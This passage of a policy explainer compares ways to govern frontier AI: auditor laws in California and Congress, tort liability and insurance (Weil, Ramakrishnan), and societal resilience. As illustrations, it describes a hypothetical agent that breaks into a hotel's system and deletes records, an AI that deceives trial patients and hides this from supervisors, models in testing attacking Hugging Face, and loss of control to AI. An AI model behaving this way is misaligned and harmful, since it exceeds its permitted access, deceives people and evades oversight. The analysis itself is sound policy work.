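The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

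Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. The July text would indefinitely stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text as of late November.

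The July bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so the new version will probably have to start again. Democrats could pass it in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate they would need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

### California's two laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq, they are the first American laws of their kind, and neither requires a developer to have an audit.

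AB 1405 makes registration compulsory. From 2029, nobody in California may sell or carry out an audit of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law unless they are on a public register. To register, an auditor must describe its services, qualifications and procedures. The law also has three rules on independence:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to affect its judgement.
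- It may not check its own earlier work.
- It may not assign anyone who had major responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

For example, an engineer who ran OpenAI's security team until May could not audit OpenAI's security in December. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the state can refer the case to the attorney general.

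SB 813 creates a voluntary qualification on top of registration. An auditor that wants the state to recognise it as an independent verification organization must show expertise in AI risks and explain how it measures them. Once recognised, it must report each year on its methods and funding sources. A developer can reuse an earlier audit done for a similar purpose, after checking it for gaps.

The final law does much less than the early version to protect developers in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that the company had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In the hospital example, the developer could present its audit as evidence that it had been careful. The hospitals could reply that the audit was shallow or that the developer had ignored its recommendations, and they could still win. Mondaq calls the exact meaning of the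 phrase unclear, so companies won't know how much an audit will protect them until courts have decided some cases.

### Newsom's order and the expert report

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. The state must now publish its criteria for recognising verifiers by 1 May 2027, and the register of auditors should also open during 2027.

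The order also asked for advice on stricter rules. The Government Operations Agency released the resulting report on 18 November, after consulting Hadfield and three other experts, Jason Goldman, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The report recommends that the state set minimum standards for developers and require independent checks throughout a model's training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under its proposals, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

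Licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or skill. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have 48 hours to report critical incidents instead of 15 days.

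CalMatters also reports a recommendation that California consider having officials, rather than developers, choose each developer's verifier. This would change the third view considerably, because verifiers could no longer attract customers by being lenient. They would still compete, but to impress the state, which would again need to know which of them did good work. The change still seems worthwhile, since officials would need that knowledge anyway to revoke the right licences.

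None of this is law yet. Freedman called the report "a detailed roadmap", and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

### Are there enough buyers and sellers?

The FRONTIER Act would create very few customers for private verifiers. If six companies had to hire a licensed verifier, they would spend a total of $6 million a year at Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for an AAL-2 audit. Even if each company spent $5 million a year, the market would be worth $30 million, or an average of $7.5 million for each of four verifiers. Like CAISI, the verifiers would have to compete with frontier developers for staff.

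With so few customers, a verifier might have only two clients and would lose half its income if one left, which would make it harder to criticise them. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with the position of bond-rating firms before the 2008 financial crisis.

It would also be hard to revoke a weak verifier's licence if only two or three verifiers had one, because the government might have no replacement. Financial auditing has a similar problem. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, the number of firms able to audit the largest multinational companies fell from five to four, and regulators have had good reason since then to avoid losing another.

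Qualified auditors are scarce too. The Center for Democracy and Technology's guidelines call for experts in subjects as different as cybersecurity, mental health and physical safety. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry is sensible, but it could exclude some of the people who know most about frontier models. The bill helps a little by letting a verifier hire specialist subcontractors while remaining responsible for their work.

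Supporters reply that few organisations do this work because nobody has to buy it. If the law guaranteed customers, they argue, people could raise money, hire staff and train new auditors. The history of accounting offers some evidence for this. American laws of 1933 and 1934 led to compulsory audits for companies with publicly traded shares, and the accounting profession grew to meet the demand. But those accountants had thousands of potential clients and already knew how to audit a set of books.

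Larger firms are also showing early signs of interest. The consulting firm Accenture is helping Anthropic with its outside evaluations, and California's AB 1405 makes entry easier for accountants by treating state-licensed ones as already meeting some of its rules. Such firms could support themselves with ordinary AI audits and keep a small team for frontier developers. Demand may also be higher than the figure of six companies implies, because Illinois will also require audits, and the FRONTIER Act would require them of large developers as well as very large ones. One verifier could serve several of these laws, though rules that let companies reuse an audit would reduce what it could charge.

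Europe's experience with medical devices is less encouraging. Private bodies certify many devices there, and a 2017 law made those bodies qualify again under stricter rules. Too few did so in time, even though manufacturers had to use them. In 2023 the EU extended its deadlines, in some cases to 2028, because hospitals might otherwise have run short of devices. Requiring companies to use verifiers may eventually attract enough of them, but there could be too few in the first years.

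The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid such a shortage by giving very large developers up to a year to hire a verifier after the department licenses the first one with room for a client. But a single small verifier could start that year-long period for all of them, and if no others followed, it would have a monopoly. Congress could instead delay the requirement until several verifiers had enough staff to cover every developer, and have CAISI do the most urgent assessments until then. The bill does require a yearly report to Congress on how many verifiers have licences, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out.

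## Fourth view: hold developers liable and let insurers price the risk

The third view depends on skilled verifiers, who are still scarce. Supporters of the fourth view would instead rely on courts and insurers, which already exist. A developer could release a model whenever it liked, but courts would make it pay for harm the model caused, and insurers would charge riskier developers more.

### The case for acting through courts

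In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that developers take too many risks because other people suffer much of the resulting harm. A developer profits from releasing a model early, but strangers may die if the model helps terrorists build a weapon. Tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation, can make the developer pay for some of that harm.

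Developers also know their own systems best. Suppose an engineer knows that a $1 million improvement in monitoring would cut the chance of an attack that would cause $1 billion in damage from 2% to 1%. If the company expects to have to pay for that damage, the improvement saves it $10 million on average, so it has a good reason to make the improvement even if no official has heard of the weakness.

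Liability also does not require anyone to define a safe model in advance. Officials who set a standard before release must guess how models will fail, while a jury can examine a model that has failed and hear experts from both sides explain why. A fixed standard gives a company little reason to exceed it, but a company that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to invent better safeguards.

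Courts can also deal with harms too small for an audit of catastrophic risk to cover.

The threat of damages works only if developers believe it. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal, Weil points out that a court cannot announce its policy before it has a case to decide. He therefore wants legislatures to settle the rules early.

### Regulating use and leaving development alone

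A different group also prefers lawsuits and prosecutions to audits, but mainly wants them aimed at people who misuse AI. Matt Perault (2025) writes in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that "policy should focus on how AI is used, not how AI is built". He wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups. If someone hurts another person with a hammer, he argues, the law punishes the attacker and does not dictate how to make hammers. He adds that complicated rules on development require lawyers, whom large companies can afford and start-ups can't.

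In the hospital example, a rule about use would make the criminal gang responsible. If the police never found the gang, the hospitals would get nothing and the developer would have no new reason to improve its safeguards. The hammer comparison is also imperfect, because a hammer's maker cannot monitor customers or take the hammer back, while a developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor users and cut off their access. The hammer's maker is also already liable if a defect makes the head fly off.

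The firm's later proposal, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, is less one-sided. It says that AI should not be a "liability shield" and would let states continue to hear tort claims. In negligence cases, judges would consider whether the defendant took good-faith precautions suited to its industry and size. The proposal also suggests that a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, which goes beyond regulating use.

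Clyde Wayne Crews takes a harder line in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine*, writing of federal plans for AI that "the threat is less that private firms will misbehave than that government will". He would rely on competition, contracts and private insurance to contain the risk. But the hospitals had no contract with the developer, and a company that doesn't expect to pay for harming strangers has little reason to insure against doing so.

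### What a claimant would have to prove

A travel agency uses an AI agent (software that can carry out tasks by itself) to compare room prices. When a small hotel's website blocks the agent, the agent guesses a password, gets into the hotel's computer system and deletes the booking records. The hotel, which has never dealt with the agency or the agent's developer, loses $300,000. It could sue the agency, but suppose it sues the developer.

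In the United States, it could try three kinds of claim.

| Claim | What the hotel must prove | What may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed the hotel a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the loss by that failure | The loss may be purely financial; better care might not have prevented it |
| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | Releasing the agent was an abnormally dangerous activity, and that danger caused the loss | Courts may not consider AI agents dangerous or unusual enough |
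| Product liability | The agent was a product, it was defective, and the defect caused the loss | The court may treat software as a service, or find the design reasonable |

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the only one of these that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, and that it is the best foundation for AI cases. If the hotel showed that the developer never tested what its agents do when a website blocks them, it would still have to show that such a test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would have fixed it.

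Ramakrishnan reports that Weil, in another paper, expects this last step to be difficult because nobody can trace a decision through a model's internal workings. Ramakrishnan answers that courts already relax the burden of proof in similar cases. If a company fails to warn customers of a danger, for example, a court may presume that they would have heeded a warning.

The type of loss could be a bigger obstacle. Negligence law covers injury and property damage, but rarely a purely financial loss. If the agent had burnt out the hotel's server, the claim would be fairly ordinary, but a claim for lost bookings is more doubtful. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. He would also let a jury treat the break-in itself as enough evidence of carelessness to find in the hotel's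 favour.

Under strict liability, a developer must pay for the harm its AI causes, however careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which already fall under this rule. But an AI agent that compares hotel prices is far less dangerous, and the rule applies only to uncommon activities. Courts have also generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them.

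Product liability is often less strict than it sounds. The hotel's complaint would be about the agent's design, and since 1998 an influential guide for American judges has recommended weighing a design's risks against its usefulness. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that this is closer to negligence. The hotel might have to show that a safer design was available, such as an agent that stops and asks a person for help when a website blocks it. Some courts instead ask whether a product is as safe as consumers expect. That test would help the hotel, because consumers don't expect price-comparison software to break into computers.

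Product liability also usually requires that someone sold or distributed the product, so it would be a poor fit for harm done with stolen model weights or for an attack by a model still in testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Negligence could cover both cases.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes strict liability, compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages (a sum that a court adds to ordinary compensation) for risks too large to insure. He presented the proposal again in a February 2026 talk, Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

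The third part is the most original. Ordinary damages cannot make a company pay in full for a catastrophe, because the company would go bankrupt first or, in the worst case, no court would survive to award them. Weil would make the company pay earlier, when a smaller accident shows that it had been taking a much larger risk.

He imagines an AI system recruiting patients for a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. But the system might have concealed its behaviour until it could do something far worse. Suppose the jury decides that using it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Punitive damages equal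 to that amount would give each of the 100 participants another $20 million.

American courts would not award these punitive damages today. They normally require malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award a large multiple of the compensation. Here the multiple would be 200. There is also no precedent for calculating punitive damages from a disaster that did not happen. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules, but that legislatures are more likely to do it.

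### Objections to Weil's proposal

The award depends on the jury's estimate of a risk that nobody knows how to measure. If the jury had put the risk at 0.02%, the punitive damages would have been $200 million instead of $2 billion. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be, and must do so before anything has gone wrong. This is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate more reliable. Developers and insurers would struggle to plan for awards that could vary tenfold.

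Near misses may also be too rare for punitive damages to work. Weil accepts that the threat of punitive damages for smaller accidents will not deter a developer that expects its first serious accident to be a catastrophe. A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making the large ones less likely. For example, it could train its system never to lie to patients but leave it just as willing to deceive its supervisors about other things. In the discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that damages should therefore depend heavily on whether the measures that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk, which would give the jury a second difficult estimate to make.

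Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability could discourage useful models. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to steal from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, although it receives only part of the benefit to honest students. Weil answers that government should reward such benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes, and still make developers pay for harm. He also aims strict liability at abnormally dangerous systems, which may not include a programming tutor. But Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw that line clearly, because some abilities, such as finding flaws in complicated software, are useful to both hospitals and criminals.

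Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether strict liability is needed. Weil says negligence law covers how carefully a company acts, and does not treat withholding a model as a precaution the company should have taken. Ramakrishnan cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company can be negligent simply by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and he expects courts to reason similarly about a model too dangerous to release.

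His most surprising objection is that strict liability can make a company less careful when the possible harm is greater than everything it owns. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that could do $200 billion of damage. It can choose between three safety programmes:

| Cost of the programme | Remaining risk of disaster | Expected loss to society | Expected loss to the company under strict liability |
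|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The third programme is best for society. But under strict liability the company can lose at most its $5 billion, so moving from the first programme to the second would cost it $40 million and save it only $25 million.

Negligence can do better. If courts accepted the second programme as reasonable care, a company that chose it would owe nothing after a disaster. Its total cost would be $50 million, while the first programme and expected damages would together cost $60 million. But if courts demanded the third programme, the company would still save money by choosing the first and risking the damages. Weil designed near-miss damages to solve this problem by making the company pay while it still has money. They would do so only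 if a near miss came before the disaster, and even then a company could not pay more in punitive damages than it owns.

### How insurance could prevent harm

Weil and Arnold (2025) commented on a plan for California state policy in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They warned the state that insurance would probably not work without liability. Once developers expect to pay damages, an insurer can influence them in several ways before anyone is hurt.

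An insurer can adjust the premium. If it expects a 2% chance of a $200 million claim each year, it must charge at least $4 million. If better monitoring would halve that chance, the insurer can offer the developer a discount of up to $2 million for installing it. An insurer can also exclude a risk, for example by refusing to pay for break-ins by agents that work without human approval. The developer must then add the approval step or bear that risk itself. Insurers can also inspect what they insure. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured because preventing an explosion was cheaper than paying for one.

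Weil would make insurance compulsory for potentially dangerous systems. A developer could deploy such a system only if it found affordable cover or persuaded its investors to put up enough money to insure itself. Weil concedes that this is partly a before-the-fact rule. It would give insurers something close to the veto that supporters of the second view want for government, though a developer refused by one insurer could try another.

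Weil rejects the model of American nuclear power, where a 1957 law requires operators to buy insurance but caps their liability. A cap makes insurance easier to get, but the public bears the cost of the worst accidents, which he thinks are the risk developers most need to worry about.

Insurers would find frontier AI hard to price. They usually estimate risk from years of past claims, and there are few claims for the newest models. They also rely on customers not all having accidents at once. If thousands of businesses use the same model, one flaw could produce thousands of claims in the same week.

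### What insurers have done

Until recently, many insurance policies covered AI without mentioning it. For example, a policy against data breaches might pay for one that an AI system caused. Insurers are now stating explicitly whether they cover AI, and more often they exclude it, according to the law firm Fenwick.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a business's general liability policy. The definition of generative AI is broad enough to cover every frontier model. It includes any model trained on data that can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by Big I, an association of insurance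 agents.

Insurers can choose whether to use these forms. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quoted a lawyer in July who had seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. Some insurers have gone further and written "absolute" exclusions, which remove all cover for losses involving the use or development of AI, according to Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) lists cyber insurance, property insurance and cover for professional mistakes among the other policies that might apply to AI losses. If the travel agency's general policy had the new exclusion, the agency would have to hope that its cyber policy covered the hotel's claim.

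A few companies, however, have started selling insurance for AI risks. In 2025, Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers businesses when their AI tools perform badly. The AI Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits of AI agents. These products are mainly for businesses that use or sell AI tools and would not come close to covering a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

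So far, insurers have done more to avoid the risk than to price it. An exclusion may persuade a business to use AI more cautiously, but an insurer that will never pay for AI accidents has no reason to inspect anyone's model.

### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

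The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can make the same presumption if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm.

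But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. The directive excludes property that its owner uses only for work, and data used even partly for work. A company that owned the hotel in the example could not claim. If a similar attack hit European hospitals, the families of patients who died could claim, but the hospitals could not claim for their computers.

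Developers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict it. The defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, whose behaviour often surprises their developers. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier but abandoned it in 2025, so claims outside the product rules still depend mainly on national law.

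The United States has no federal law on liability for AI. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would let people sue developers under rules based on product liability. California has passed two narrower laws. AB 316 stops a defendant from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, so the developer in the hotel example could not blame the agent. SB 243 lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

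American courts have not yet resolved whether AI is a product. In 2025, a federal court in Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot was a product. This was an early ruling on whether the case could continue, and Ramakrishnan notes that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed it. Courts have also disagreed about other software. A Missouri appeals court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product, but a California court decided that social media platforms were not products and let negligence claims against them continue.

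Differences like these are one reason some people want Congress to intervene. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who argues that separate state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt small developers. Like critics of OpenAI's blueprint, Weil fears that Congress would block state rules before adopting its own.

### Why courts and insurers may need audits

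A negligence case depends on what a reasonable developer would have done, so someone has to know what good practice is. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in America because courts ask what is reasonable, not merely what is common. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, another case about a teenager's suicide, OpenAI's defence is that it tested its model thoroughly before release. A jury cannot judge that claim without records of the tests and someone qualified to explain whether the tests were good enough.

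Such people may be hard to find. Ramakrishnan points out that many experts outside the leading developers used to work for them, and some probably still own shares in them. Testing organisations also need the developers' permission to study their models, so they may not want to testify against the developers. An audit completed before the accident would give the court evidence from someone who worked for neither side in the lawsuit. In California a jury can already take an audit into account, though the audit doesn't decide the case. Insurers need much the same information earlier, when they set the premium.

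The fourth view assumes that developers will use what they know about risks, but liability can also discourage them from producing that information. A company that investigates a danger creates documents that a claimant's lawyers can use to show it knew about the risk, which could expose it to punitive damages as well as compensation. A developer might even prefer to publish its model's weights, because without the developer's logs, victims would find it harder to prove which model an attacker had used.

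Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures make any developer pay extra damages if it harms someone without having hired competent, independent people to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, the company's directors could also be personally liable. This would make avoiding an audit more expensive, but it would have little effect on a company that expected never to lose a case.

He concludes that the law should require developers to investigate their risks and give independent experts or officials the power to check. In 2024, he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now writes that they are emerging.

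## Fifth view: prepare society to absorb and repair the harm

Supporters of the fifth view emphasize preparing the rest of society for harm more than using audits, vetoes, licences and lawsuits to change what developers do. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever rules the leading companies follow, so they want hospitals, utilities, laboratories and governments to be able to withstand an attack and recover from it.

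### Why limits on a few developers may only buy time

As opponents of a government veto point out, blocking one company's model gains only the time until another company releases a similar one.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect more companies to be able to train models of a given capability as training gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. In 2022 another company, Mosaic, said it could match GPT-3 at one-tenth of that price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had required. A rule for every model above a fixed level of capability would therefore cover more and more small firms, and one day perhaps private citizens. If governments instead regulated only the most advanced models of the day, older models that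 were still dangerous would fall outside the rule.

Safeguards also fail. Some developers release models without any, and people who have a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers. Even safeguards that work can get in the way of legitimate users, because a model that refuses questions about viruses frustrates medical students as well as terrorists.

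A hospital's own defences avoid most of these problems. Offline patient records are useful whether the attackers used an American model, a stolen one or no AI at all.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from a model to the damage it causes into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Testing, filters and release decisions affect the first two steps. Adaptation, as they define it, reduces the damage from the last three without changing the first two.

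In one of the paper's examples, a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal secrets about weapons. The company can make the staff's addresses harder to find (*avoidance*), train staff to recognise fake messages (*defence*), and keep some false documents on its servers so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot rely on them (*remedy*). The paper applies the same three stages to larger threats.

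| Stage | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Election manipulation | Loss of control to AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International agreements on prosecuting attackers; better detection of intrusions | Criminal penalties; proof that social media users are human | Limits on automating high-stakes decisions |
| Defence | AI that finds and repairs software flaws; shared warnings | Public awareness campaigns; records of where an image came from | Human approval; audits; protection for whistleblowers |
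| Remedy | Compensation; backup systems; practised repair plans | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a new election | Removing harmful AI systems from powerful roles |

Only the remedies are strictly after the fact. Avoidance and defence come earlier, but society provides them, and they assume that the dangerous model already exists. The last column is the least reassuring because its defences include audits and its remedy works only if people still have enough power to remove the AI system.

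Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation alongside rules on developers, and write that their main concern is that readers might mistake it for a replacement. They want outside assessments to inform important decisions about AI, and they want developers to release models in stages so that society has time to prepare. Preparation also requires information to identify threats, choose responses and check whether they work, and evaluations before release are one of the best ways to learn about a threat early. Even with good information, people can be slow to act, as when countries took decades to reduce smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

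Some countries are also much better prepared than others. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a society is to AI risks and how well it can cope and adapt. A developer using such indicators might find a model tolerable in a country with well-defended hospitals but too dangerous in one whose hospitals run old software.

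### The argument for resilience over restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study AI policy, are more critical of restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will probably change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that policymakers should focus on resilience.

They borrow a scheme from Marchant and Stevens, who compare four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution apply before harm occurs, and both work poorly for AI because people cannot easily identify its risks before using it. Liability applies afterwards and works better, although causation is hard to prove and liability can discourage useful products. Resilience combines measures taken before and after harm.

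Narayanan and Kapoor's main target is nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Examples are export controls, licences to build models and bans on publishing weights. They make several arguments against it:

- The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and criminals can ignore a licensing rule.
- If everyone depends on a few models, one flaw exposes everyone. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.
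- Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary enormously and have no sound basis, so they cannot justify restricting people's freedom.
- Defences against existing bioterrorism, such as controls on dangerous materials, also work against terrorists who use AI.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their view of safety. He thinks AI is unusual because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, which could justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Nuclear controls worked partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, and AI has no equivalent. If restrictions can delay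 access by only months, they argue, the urgent task is to use that time to prepare.

Other readers accept only part of the argument. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the comparison with earlier technologies but suggests the policy conclusions may still be right, because defenders need to keep up with attackers who are gaining new abilities. A review in the online law journal Jotwell finds the argument does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

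The attack on Hugging Face also complicates an argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 paper. They argued that dangerous faults would appear early, because an AI system would have to behave well in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. This fault did appear early, but it appeared when models still in testing attacked another company.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger against the second view than against audits, because an auditor who publishes a report does not limit who can have a model. They recommend transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems. In their later essay, they list auditing among the policies that both sides of the debate support, and they say that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time.

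They acknowledge their plan's main weakness. A president can restrict a company with one order, but resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies and local bodies, which the American government often manages badly. Resilience could also be expensive. If basic protection cost $1 million per hospital, defending the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States would cost $6 billion, or 1,200 times the lowest estimate for a year of AAL-2 audits of five developers. The comparison is not quite fair, because the hospitals would also gain protection from ordinary criminals, but it helps explain why governments are tempted to act on a handful of companies first.

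### OpenAI's twenty ideas

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) came out on 6 April, two months before the company's blueprint for a federal law. Fortune (2026) reported that the 13-page paper covered subjects from the tax system to the length of the working day. OpenAI called its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited comments. It had received more than 400 by June.

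OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists 11 ideas about the economy and nine about what OpenAI calls a resilient society. The table below starts with the economic ideas. It uses OpenAI's one-line descriptions to classify each idea by whether it acts on developers before harm or on society afterwards.

| Idea | What it would do | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Worker voice | Give workers a formal say in how AI is used at work | Doubtful: on employers, before harm |
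| AI-first entrepreneurs | Help workers start businesses that use AI | Doubtful: spreads benefits more than it repairs harm |
| Right to AI | Make AI affordable and widely available | Doubtful: spreads benefits |
| Modern tax base | Rely more on taxing capital and gains from AI | Society, afterwards |
| Public wealth fund | Give all citizens a share of AI-driven growth | Society, afterwards |
| Grid expansion | Build energy infrastructure for AI | Doubtful: helps AI grow |
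| Efficiency dividends | Turn productivity gains into better pay and benefits or shorter hours | Society, afterwards |
| Adaptive safety nets | Expand cash support, training and wage insurance automatically when disruption passes a threshold | Society, afterwards |
| Portable benefits | Let healthcare and pensions follow workers between jobs | Society, afterwards |
| Human-centred work | Expand jobs in care, education and community services | Society, afterwards |
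| Scientific discovery | Build laboratories that use AI | Doubtful: spreads benefits |
| Safety systems | Detect and prevent misuse in fields such as cybersecurity and biology | Doubtful: on society or developers, before harm |
| AI trust stack | Let people verify what an AI system produced or did | Doubtful: on both, before and after harm |
| Auditing regimes | Develop standards and auditors for frontier AI | Developers, before harm |
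| Containment playbooks | Plan how to limit harm from dangerous or uncontrolled AI | Society, afterwards, with developers' help |
| Corporate governance | Make developers accountable to the public interest | Developers, before harm |
| Guardrails for government | Limit how governments use AI | Doubtful: on governments, before harm |
| Public input | Give the public a say in how AI systems are designed | Developers, before harm |
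| Incident reporting | Have companies tell authorities about failures and near misses | Doubtful: on developers, mostly after harm |
| International network | Share risk information, coordinate tests and respond to crises | Doubtful: on both, before and after harm |

Only three ideas clearly act on developers before harm occurs, and of these, only auditing would have outsiders check whether a model is safe. Seven clearly act on society afterwards. Six of them deal with people's work and income, so the containment playbooks are the only clear after-the-fact remedy for a disaster.

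OpenAI would also limit which models need audits. It wants to develop standards and a network of auditors now, but only to "prepare for a future" in which "a narrow set of highly capable models that pose national security risks" require audits before and after release. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm would probably not qualify, however many people used it. The proposal also applies to particular models, whereas the June blueprint would have auditors examine every large frontier developer each year.

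A containment playbook would help in the hospital example. It could specify who calls whom when an attack starts, which accounts the developer closes, which networks the hospitals disconnect and who is authorized to order a shutdown. Most of this works only while the developer still controls the model. If the gang had a copy of the weights, the plan would have to rely on the hospitals and the police.

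### Anthropic's proposals on resilience

The second half of Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework gives far more detail on how to withstand biological and cyber attacks. Anthropic wants governments to start now, because stockpiles and warning systems take years to build. It says the biological measures would complement developers' duties and also help against natural outbreaks.

For biology, the measures form three layers. Prevention includes requiring DNA manufacturers to check orders for dangerous sequences and verify who the buyers are. Detection relies on biosurveillance, which is monitoring for signs of an outbreak, including outbreaks of previously unknown diseases. Preparedness includes stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers, cleaner air in public buildings, and factories that can quickly switch to making a new vaccine.

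For cybersecurity, Anthropic proposes sending engineers to water utilities, school districts and regional hospitals that cannot afford their own. It also proposes a national reserve of equipment for electricity and water systems, since replacements can take a long time to arrive. It wants the national cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as it does now, and to process each in less than seven days.

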